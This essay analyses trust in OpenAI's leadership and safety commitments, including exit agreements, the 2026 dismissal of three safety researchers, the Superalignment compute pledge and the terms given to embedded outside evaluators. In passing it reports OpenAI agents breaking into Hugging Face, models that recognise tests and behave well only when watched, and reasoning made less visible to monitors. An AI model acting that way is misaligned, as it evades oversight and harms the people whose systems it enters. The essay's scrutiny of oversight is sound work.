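Departing staff who had lost confidence in OpenAI could not easily say so. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

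Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity or stop people selling it. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise.

This makes much of the earlier evidence about the mood inside OpenAI unreliable. Before May 2024, a departing employee who said nothing might have been content, or might have been protecting their savings. A rise in public criticism afterwards may show only that criticism had become less financially risky.

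On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have little obligation to share what they know about risks, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent employees from doing so. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked the companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

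Four of the signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. Seven months earlier, more than 700 of their colleagues had signed a letter against the board under their own names. The ousted chief executive supported that earlier letter and was likely to return, so signing it was safe, and perhaps safer than not signing.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

By autumn 2026 OpenAI was several times larger and had just been through the break-in at Hugging Face. It had asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on that investigation. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the safety lab Apollo Research, also took part. The third, Jasmine Wang, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system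 is safe enough to use.

Korbak and Balesni also worked on monitorability, or how easily people can spot bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. On 1 September The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. The technique reportedly improves the model's performance and makes its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

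OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, and the Journal broke the news the same day. In its first statement, the company accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but didn't describe the information or what they had done with it. A week later the researchers published their own accounts. The table combines their joint letter with what each of them said separately.

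| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. OpenAI's head of safety told him this in a meeting and gave him nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation |
| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |
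| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people supported the work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak said that after the meeting a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). All three denied being the source of The Information's article. They pointed out that the article had damaged their own project, an agreement between companies to limit models that nobody can monitor.

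They addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the three groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to honour its recent promise to place outside auditors inside OpenAI, to keep its models monitorable and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and wrote that they had had no chance to answer it because OpenAI had never raised it with them. They closed with a reminder that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that had helped bring Altman back.

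OpenAI responded within hours that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that the company praised the researchers' "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. That is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account of the meeting, unless the head of safety gave him a reason the company wouldn't repeat.

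The two sides also disagree about whether there was a rule to break. In a 9 October post quoted by ABC News, OpenAI said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and the company was making up its policies as it went along. Publishing the relevant policy and the date it took effect would do much to settle this without revealing any secret.

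The most awkward evidence for the researchers came out on 22 October, when the Journal reported what security staff had found on the phones. Some of the three had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The researchers hadn't mentioned Signal in their letter. Many security-minded people use disappearing messages out of habit, but in this case the deleted messages might have shown that the conversations were harmless.

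Parts of the researchers' story should be easy for OpenAI to check. The IT department presumably has a record of Wang's request, the executive would know when she reported the email, and Balesni's managers know what he told them. The company has not publicly confirmed or contradicted any of these details. On 23 October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and had given no date for announcing them.

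### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

The three researchers' main complaint was about the effect on the employees who stayed. They wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" and that fear would stop colleagues from raising concerns or consulting outsiders.

Even if OpenAI's denial is true, this could still happen, because a denial about the company's motive doesn't show cautious employees which conduct is safe. Suppose safety staff have 100 conversations a month with outside experts, and the company would dismiss someone over ten of them. If staff know which ten, they drop those and keep the other 90. If they know only that ten are dangerous, each conversation carries a 10% risk of dismissal. Staff who value their jobs more than ten times as much as a typical conversation will then give up all 100. OpenAI would lose 90 conversations it had no objection to, and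 it might have learned of a danger from some of them.

Earlier dismissals make the guessing worse. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also involved a disputed leak and outside researchers. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. People still suspected another reason, though a specific reason at least gives both sides something to prove or disprove.

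Researchers have found that employees often stay silent about problems even in ordinary companies. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in fields such as consulting, finance and the media. Thirty-four could recall an important issue that they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Twelve said they feared being labelled or thought badly of, eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten believed speaking up would be futile, and nine feared punishment. Some gave more than one reason.

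Punishment came fourth on that list. If OpenAI's staff are similar, a promise not to retaliate addresses only part of the problem. Someone who expects managers to listen politely and release the model anyway may keep quiet without being afraid. Kokotajlo's account of 2024, in which people gave up one after another, sounds more like this. However, there were few interviewees, and most had routine grievances. Safety researchers may feel a stronger duty to speak when they believe lives are at stake.

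So far, the evidence that the October dismissals silenced anyone comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed. They know their former colleagues well, but they also have an interest in showing that the company harmed others besides the three of them. Frightened employees are unlikely to say so themselves, because they are afraid to speak out.

### What broken promises do

The researchers describe what organisational psychologists call a breach of the psychological contract. This contract is what an employee believes the employer owes them in return for their work, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The employee experiences a breach when the employer seems to have failed to deliver. Korbak, Wang and Balesni believed that OpenAI wanted its safety staff to argue openly and draw on outside experts, and that it then dismissed them for doing so.

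Sandra Robinson tested how such breaches affect trust in *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract* (1996). She questioned 125 newly hired managers after they had accepted the job, after 18 months and after 30 months. This timing was the strength of her method, because researchers who ask about trust and broken promises on the same day can't tell whether the broken promises lowered trust or whether distrustful people see more broken promises.

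She found both effects. Managers who trusted their employer less when they joined reported more breaches 18 months later. Managers who reported breaches then trusted the employer less, and this loss of trust helped explain why they later contributed less to the firm. After a breach, managers who had started with high trust lost less of it than those who had started with low trust, probably because they were more inclined to see a broken promise as an accident or a misunderstanding.

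This would suggest that OpenAI's most devoted staff should be the most forgiving. But Joel Brockner, Tom Tyler and Rochelle Cooper-Schneider (1992) found the reverse among employees who had kept their jobs through a round of layoffs and members of the public who had dealt with the police and courts. Those most committed to the institution beforehand reacted worst when they thought it had acted unfairly.

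The two results may be compatible because they concern different offences. Robinson's managers judged whether the firm had delivered things like pay, promotion and training, and a loyal employee can easily excuse a late promotion. Brockner and his colleagues asked about fairness, and a process that seems unfair is harder to excuse. The October dismissals, with a verbal reason and a guard at the door, look much more like an unfair process than a late promotion. If so, OpenAI risks losing the trust of the people who joined because they believed in its mission, who are also the most likely to work on safety.

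Hao Zhao, Sandy Wayne and colleagues (2007) pooled 51 studies of broken psychological contracts and found that breaches were associated with distrust, lower job satisfaction, weaker commitment and a stronger intention to quit, but not reliably with actually quitting. People who feel betrayed by their employer often stay, because they have a mortgage, unvested shares or colleagues they like.

### Leaving, speaking out and staying silent

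Departures alone are an unreliable measure of employees' distrust. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation in decline, leaving it or complaining to it, and argued that loyalty persuades people to stay and complain for longer. Someone who stops trusting the company's leaders may also stay and say nothing. An outsider may therefore reach different conclusions about trust from employees' statements, departures and silence.

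Sutskever gave contradictory signals. He accused Altman of lying, signed the letter demanding his return, and on leaving in May 2024 wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and its other leaders. A researcher counting signatures and public statements would have recorded him as expressing confidence twice, although he then left to found a competing company. People choose their public words with colleagues, lawyers and former friends in mind. Employees who leave to join or start competitors also have a commercial reason to criticise, so their criticism needs as much discounting as polite statements do.

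Departures are harder to fake than statements, but they have to be compared with turnover elsewhere. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers data, estimated in 2025 that 67% of the people OpenAI had hired were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta. OpenAI kept a clearly smaller share of its hires than the two AI laboratories most like it, but a slightly larger share than Meta, which had had no comparable leadership crisis. The figures cover all kinds of staff and don't separate those who lost faith from those who got a better offer. The loss of half the safety staff in 2024 is more striking because it was concentrated in one group, but that group had only 30 people by Kokotajlo's count, and several colleagues may follow when a popular manager leaves.

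Safety staff also lose confidence in companies and leave them when there has been no unexplained dismissal. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and no unexplained dismissal there had prompted him. Dario Amodei left OpenAI well before the 2023 crisis. Some safety researchers will conclude that their employer is moving too fast no matter how openly it treats its staff, so a count of resignations at OpenAI overstates the damage its leadership crises did.

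David Robinson's resignation shows how easily one cause of a departure can be mistaken for another. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October, two days after the dismissals, he published an essay in The Atlantic announcing that he had quit after three and a half years because the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and his resignation. He argued that OpenAI finds its mistakes by releasing products and fixing what goes wrong, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. Similarly, Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head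 of safety systems when a reorganisation merged OpenAI's safety and research teams under one leader, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes.

Silence is the hardest of the three to measure and probably the most important for safety claims, because retention figures don't show when a researcher stays but stops objecting. OpenAI could learn a lot from an anonymous staff survey that asked the same questions every few months, such as whether people would feel safe reporting a failed test or contacting an outside evaluator. Published results from before and after October 2026 would be better evidence than statements by either side.

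Outsiders have one rough measure of employees' trust, which is how many of them sign petitions. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition that popularised a term Wang had coined. The company had about 4,500 employees in the spring of 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, so the signatories were somewhere between 5% and 9% of the staff. If a similar petition now attracted far fewer names, the reason could be fear, agreement with the company, or the departure of people who had signed the first one.

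## Are safety commitments believed less after an unexplained crisis?

An unexplained crisis gives people a reason to doubt a company's promises, because it makes them less sure that its leaders are candid. How much more they should doubt a particular promise depends largely on whether outsiders would find out if the company broke it. Pollsters don't seem to have asked about specific commitments, so the best available evidence is a theory of credibility and AI companies' record on their promises.

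### Cheap promises and checkable ones

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models how credibility grows and collapses. An adviser repeatedly gives a listener information that the listener can't check before acting on it. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Either can say anything freely, so the listener can't tell them apart by their words. After each round, the listener learns whether the advice was true, and some rounds matter much more than others.

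An enemy in this model usually tells the truth while little is at stake and saves his lie for a round that matters, because the listener would ignore him after one exposed lie. The listener is right to trust him a little more after each accurate report, but is still harmed by the eventual lie.

A safety commitment often looks like one of the high-stakes rounds. Publishing a promised report on time shows that a company will keep a promise that takes a few weeks of staff time. It is much weaker evidence that the company would hold back a product worth billions. Sobel's model also assumes that the listener always finds out what happened. If nobody learns whether a company kept its word, its credibility doesn't change either way.

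Suppose a company promises a fifth of its chips to safety research. The announcement itself costs nothing. If the company handed the chips to an independent laboratory the same day, the promise would be costly, and leaders who didn't mean it would be unlikely to go through with it. Alternatively, the company could keep the chips and let an auditor publish the share that safety researchers use. This would make the commitment verifiable, meaning that outsiders could check it without relying on the company's word. The leaders could still break it, but outsiders would see that in the auditor's figures.

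An invented example shows how an unexplained crisis can make a safety promise less believable. A listener is 70% sure that a company's leaders are candid. She thinks candid leaders keep a promise like this one 90% of the time and other leaders 30% of the time, so she gives it a 72% chance of being kept (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30). Then the company has an unexplained crisis, which she thinks is twice as likely under leaders who aren't candid. If the rates are 10% and 20%, then among 100 such companies, 7 of the 70 with candid leaders would have a crisis, and so would 6 of the other 30. Since 7 of the 13 companies in crisis have candid leaders, she is now 54% sure that this company's leaders are candid, and she gives the promise a 62% chance of being kept.

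Now suppose outsiders check whether the company keeps its promise. Candid leaders then keep it 95% of the time, and leaders who aren't candid keep it 80% of the time because they don't want to be caught breaking it. The same crisis lowers outsiders' belief that the promise will be kept only from 90.5% to 88%.

The crisis lowers the listener's confidence that the leaders are candid by 16 percentage points, with or without checks. To find how far confidence in the promise falls, multiply those 16 points by the difference between how likely candid and uncandid leaders are to keep it. Without checks, that difference is 60 percentage points, so confidence in the promise falls by about 10 points. With checks, the difference is 15 points, and confidence falls by about 2.5.

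Many real checks exist only as long as the company allows them. If leaders who aren't candid would keep a safety promise 80% of the time with checks in place and 30% of the time without them, and would end the checks half the time, they would keep the promise 55% of the time overall.

| Type of check | Belief before the crisis | Belief after one crisis | Belief after a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 62% | 52% |
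| Outside checks that the company can end | 83% | 77% | 70% |
| Outside checks that the company can't end | 90.5% | 88% | 86% |

The assumption that a crisis is twice as likely under uncandid leaders is a guess, and everything else depends on it. For November 2023, it is also unclear whose candour to judge, because Altman returned and most of the directors who had accused him left. The October 2026 dismissals are simpler in this respect, because the leaders who dismissed the three researchers must also keep the company's promises.

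### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its job was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. Chips were scarce and other teams wanted them too, so the promise would be hard to keep.

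OpenAI's promise to give its safety team a share of the computing power it had secured sounded precise, but outsiders didn't know how much it had secured. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get an equal amount each year or have to wait for most of it, so even someone with access to the company's accounts couldn't have told after ten months whether it was behind schedule.

In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned and the company broke up the team. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing several people familiar with the work, that the team had never come close to receiving the 20% share of computing power it had been promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) listed the missing computing power and the company's harsh exit agreements among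 the scandals of a few weeks. Outsiders learned of the problem only because insiders talked, at a time when those agreements still discouraged departing staff from criticising the company.

A group of US senators then asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. On 1 August 2024 Altman posted that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but the original pledge was to a single project on controlling future systems. Company-wide safety efforts could include filtering abusive chats and testing products before sale, much of which OpenAI would have had to do anyway. Outsiders can't check either version without published figures on how the company divides its chips.

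OpenAI could have broken its pledge of chips to the Superalignment team even under a stable board, because the team's work earned no revenue and nobody outside the company could count the chips. The leadership crisis may have made breaking the pledge easier, though. Before November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, sat on the board. He lost his seat in the crisis, and Jan Leike, the other leader, then had to compete for chips without an ally there. It is uncertain whether the team would have fared better without the crisis.

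This case should count heavily for anyone judging OpenAI's later promises. Most kept promises are easy ones, but this one required substantial resources, and OpenAI made it voluntarily in an area it called vital.

### Evaluators with desks at OpenAI

Outside evaluators can help the public check a company's safety claims, but only if the company gives them enough access and lets them publish what they find. METR (2026) disclosed in June that it had evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public summary. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

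That month Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators wanted this access because models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave well only while someone is watching. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, relays their interviews with TechCrunch. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI wanted to compare versions of a model saved at different points in training, to find when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wanted companies to be able to say whether a model had ever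 tried to undermine its own safety training. At present, he said, the public has to rely on the companies to look carefully and report honestly, and recent incidents suggested that by default they would do neither. Apollo stood to gain from the new access, but his description could still be accurate.

Altman promised to create outside checks, so nobody could verify his pledge until the contracts existed. The people who understood it best treated it as unproven. In mid-September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would tell TechCrunch which evaluators it would use, when they would start, what they would see or what they could publish. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, set out conditions for the companies to meet first. All of this happened before OpenAI dismissed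 the three researchers, so the dismissals can't explain the caution.

Some of the limits on the evaluators also predate the dismissals. On 22 September OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, companies would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could ask for redactions. Under the principles, assessors should also be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions.

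After the dismissals, Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use their departure as a pretext for ending its work with METR, or for giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI has not ended that work. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four assessors. The others are Apollo Research; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside them.

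The second fear looks better founded. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is stronger evidence than a rival's complaint, because Transluce had just agreed to the terms and hopes to do more work with the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes "scoped rules of access".

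Anthropic had moved faster, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors and that the company has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

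| | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December | Four months | Ongoing, by Amodei's promise |
| Team | Staff whom OpenAI must approve | Six people | Six people |
| Access | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved researchers | Internal tools and systems, much like Anthropic's own risk team |
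| Publication | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results on unreleased models, and OpenAI can ask for redactions | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | METR publishes. Anthropic can require some redactions |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thought that only two of the four could talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

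*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a team had skipped a test, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records itself or ask OpenAI to confirm the failure. Mowshowitz also notes that Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which looks to him like contract work.

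Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots exist but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI described them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, without mentioning what Altman had said on 12 September. A company can keep the Accord's promise while giving evaluators far less access than an employee has. Similarly, the computing pledge went from a specific promise to a broader one that was easier to keep.

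It's too early to say that OpenAI has broken the pledge, which had no deadline. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Critics see the pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise, but the terms are a clear improvement on June, when OpenAI's lawyers and press officers had to approve METR's summary.

The dismissals may have caused the narrower terms, since the timing and content both fit. According to Korbak and Balesni, OpenAI dismissed them over how they had dealt with outside organisations, and six weeks later it was controlling which employees could speak freely to outsiders. But a company with trade secrets and several assessors on site might have written the same rules anyway, and OpenAI had announced redactions and delays in September. Anthropic, which had no such dismissals, gave wider access, but it had also worked with METR for a year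 on reviews of its risk reports. A comparison of two companies can't separate these explanations.

OpenAI can limit its assessors' checks but can't do so quietly, which should matter to anyone who doubts the company. Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. In the invented example, that would make leaders who aren't candid less likely to cut back the checks, because people would hear about it. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee.

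In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right that METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, so it belongs in the middle row of the first table. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. But Gyges goes too far in calling the check meaningless, since METR can publish what it finds before Anthropic revokes its access.

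### Do AI companies keep their promises?

Two famous pledges are a poor sample, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, is more systematic. Starting in July 2023, companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including outside testing of their models, protection against theft and public reporting of what the models can and can't do. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and used it to grade 16 companies' public disclosures.

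OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The first seven companies to sign, including OpenAI, averaged 69%. The eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%, and Apple, which joined in 2024, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The company with the most notorious leadership crisis therefore had the best record in the study. An unexplained dismissal is evidently a poor guide to whether a company will publish the documents it promised. But the study gave no credit for anything a company kept private, so a zero for protecting weights may mean careless security or good security that the company didn't describe. The study also didn't cover the Superalignment pledge, which wasn't one of the eight commitments. It measures only the promises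 that outsiders can check, which are the ones companies have most reason to keep.

Not For Private Gain (2026) also found that much of the relevant information wasn't public when it tried in September to assess whether OpenAI was complying with its restructuring agreements. It did find early signs that the nonprofit was not overseeing the business as closely as the agreements intended.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, publishes a broader scorecard called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence from public documents and a company questionnaire, and eight independent experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company got higher than a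 D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

These grades are a weaker measure of whether companies kept their promises than the White House study, because the experts also judged how good each company's practices were. A company can keep a weak promise and score badly, or fall short of a strong one and score fairly well. The grades also predate the October 2026 dismissals by ten months, so they can't reflect any effect of those dismissals.

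Another weakness of both scorecards is that they add up promises that are easy to keep and promises that are hard to keep, when Sobel's model shows that the hard ones are much more informative. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) in August 2026, after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's own safety policy. Some business customers lost access in the middle of a task. If that account is right, OpenAI followed its policy even though it lost money and goodwill by doing so, which counts strongly in its favour. Its record on hard promises would then be mixed, given the missing chips of 2024.

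### A promise weakened in the open

Anthropic weakened an important safety promise in February 2026 without having had an unexplained crisis. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally required it to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't show that its safety measures were adequate. The new version dropped that unconditional promise. Time reported that Anthropic would now consider delaying development only if it thought both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or beat its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on risk.

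Anthropic announced the change and explained it. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that competitors were pressing ahead and that the company needed flexibility to remain viable, according to Voss. This explanation did not flatter a company known for caution, and people generally have less cause to suspect that an unflattering reason was invented. Critics could also dispute it, for example by replying that a promise to stop matters most when competitors won't stop, since that is when a company is tempted to continue.

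In the invented example, an unexplained crisis lowers the listener's confidence that the leaders are candid. After an open retreat, she may still be 70% sure of their candor, but she has learned that even candid leaders give up a burdensome promise when competition gets fierce. If she now expects candid leaders to keep such promises 75% of the time instead of 90%, an unchecked promise is about 62% believable, almost the same as after the unexplained crisis.

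A listener who has lost faith in the leaders' candour should also doubt what they say about the present, such as a statement that they have tested a model for dangerous abilities. A listener who saw the company openly retreat from a commitment has no new reason to doubt that statement, but should discount the company's promises about the future, especially those that would make it fall behind competitors.

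Anthropic's risk reports gave outsiders a way to test its safety claims. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the first report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. In May, METR published its original review, an updated version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and a list of the differences. This kind of outside review can make a company easier to check even when it has weakened a promise.

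Openness is a limited defence, because a company can honestly explain every retreat from its commitments and still keep retreating. Kaplan's reason would also justify further concessions for as long as a competitor was moving quickly. Voss concludes that companies can revise voluntary commitments whenever these become commercially inconvenient, and Anthropic's change is a fair example.

Still, a reader who had dismissed all of Anthropic's promises in February would have been too pessimistic about its September pledge to admit evaluators, since METR's staff began work there about a month later.

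## What repairs trust, and did OpenAI's repairs meet the test?

Companies sometimes win back trust after a scandal, and management researchers have a fairly detailed theory of how. *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) sets out what an employer should do after a fraud, a fatal accident or any other failure serious enough to threaten its legitimacy. The theory covers employees' trust, and Gillespie and Dietz built it from earlier experiments and case histories without testing it. It is still a useful standard for judging OpenAI's repairs because it requires much more than a well-chosen statement.

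### Two tasks and four stages

A company in this position has to limit distrust by making the offence hard to repeat, through new rules, monitoring, punishments and the removal of bad incentives. It also has to demonstrate trustworthiness by apologising, compensating people and keeping its new promises.

Gillespie and Dietz expect the right balance between good work and controls to depend on the offence. Good work does much to restore confidence after a blunder but not after dishonesty, because dishonest people can behave honestly when it suits them. After dishonesty, controls that would prevent another lie are more convincing. The two also expect people to give a company more credit for controls it adopts voluntarily than for ones a government imposes.

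The repair itself has four stages:

- Immediate response. Leaders admit that something went wrong, express regret, announce a full investigation and deal with any obvious danger. They don't guess at the causes yet.
- Diagnosis. Investigators work out what went wrong across the whole organisation, and the company shares what they found.
- Reforming interventions. The company changes whatever the diagnosis showed to be faulty. Where it was to blame, it apologises and makes amends.
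- Evaluation. Someone checks whether the reforms are working. Gillespie and Dietz consider this helpful but not essential.

For OpenAI, the diagnosis matters most. Gillespie and Dietz predict that an investigation raises trust only if it is accurate and transparent, and lowers trust if it falls short on either. They acknowledge that a frank report may do damage at first, especially if it exposes dishonesty. But employees know a lot about their own company, so some can contradict an incomplete report, and they are likely to take a withheld report as a sign that the company has something to hide.

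Gillespie and Dietz argue that a single contradiction can undermine several good reforms, because people who have just been let down look out for the next betrayal. An ethics code does little, for example, if managers still reward staff for hitting targets by any means. Gillespie and Dietz call the absence of such contradictions congruence.

### Two companies that recovered

The German engineering company Siemens had a reputation for high ethical standards until November 2006, when police and prosecutors raided its headquarters. Investigators eventually found more than €2.3 billion in suspicious payments, and managers had been bribing officials for over three decades to win contracts. In *Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations*, Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer (2015) reconstructed the aftermath from 458 newspaper articles and a few interviews, and counted 43 anti-corruption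 measures. The table sorts some of the main ones by Gillespie and Dietz's stages.

| Stage | What Siemens did |
|---|---|
| Immediate response | Appointed an ombudsman and tightened its guidelines in the month of the raid |
| Diagnosis | Ordered an independent investigation of its internal controls, then a forensic check of suspicious payments |
| Reforming interventions | Replaced its chair and chief executive, built a compliance department of almost 900 people, opened a whistleblower hotline and punished about 500 employees |
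| Evaluation | Accepted an outside monitor, the former finance minister Theo Waigel, who reported on its controls |

Outsiders could learn what had happened at Siemens from court cases, without relying on the company's own account. A Munich court fined Siemens €201 million in 2007, and in December 2008 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking the law against foreign bribery.

Investors, anti-corruption groups and journalists started to trust Siemens again during 2008, but its employees' trust never showed the same recovery. Employees resented the new rules more than the monitoring or the punishments. One guideline on presents and invitations ran to ten pages, and the works council, which represents staff, called the new rules "totally impracticable" and considered legal action. Siemens then spent years undoing some of its changes. Six of the 13 rule changes that Eberl and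 colleagues list simplified or relaxed earlier ones.

Newspapers report complaints more readily than satisfaction, so the study may exaggerate the gap between staff and outsiders. The timing also doesn't prove that the new rules caused the recovery. Still, the resentment suggests that strict rules about who may talk to whom could reassure an AI company's investors while driving away the safety staff whose judgement outsiders most need.

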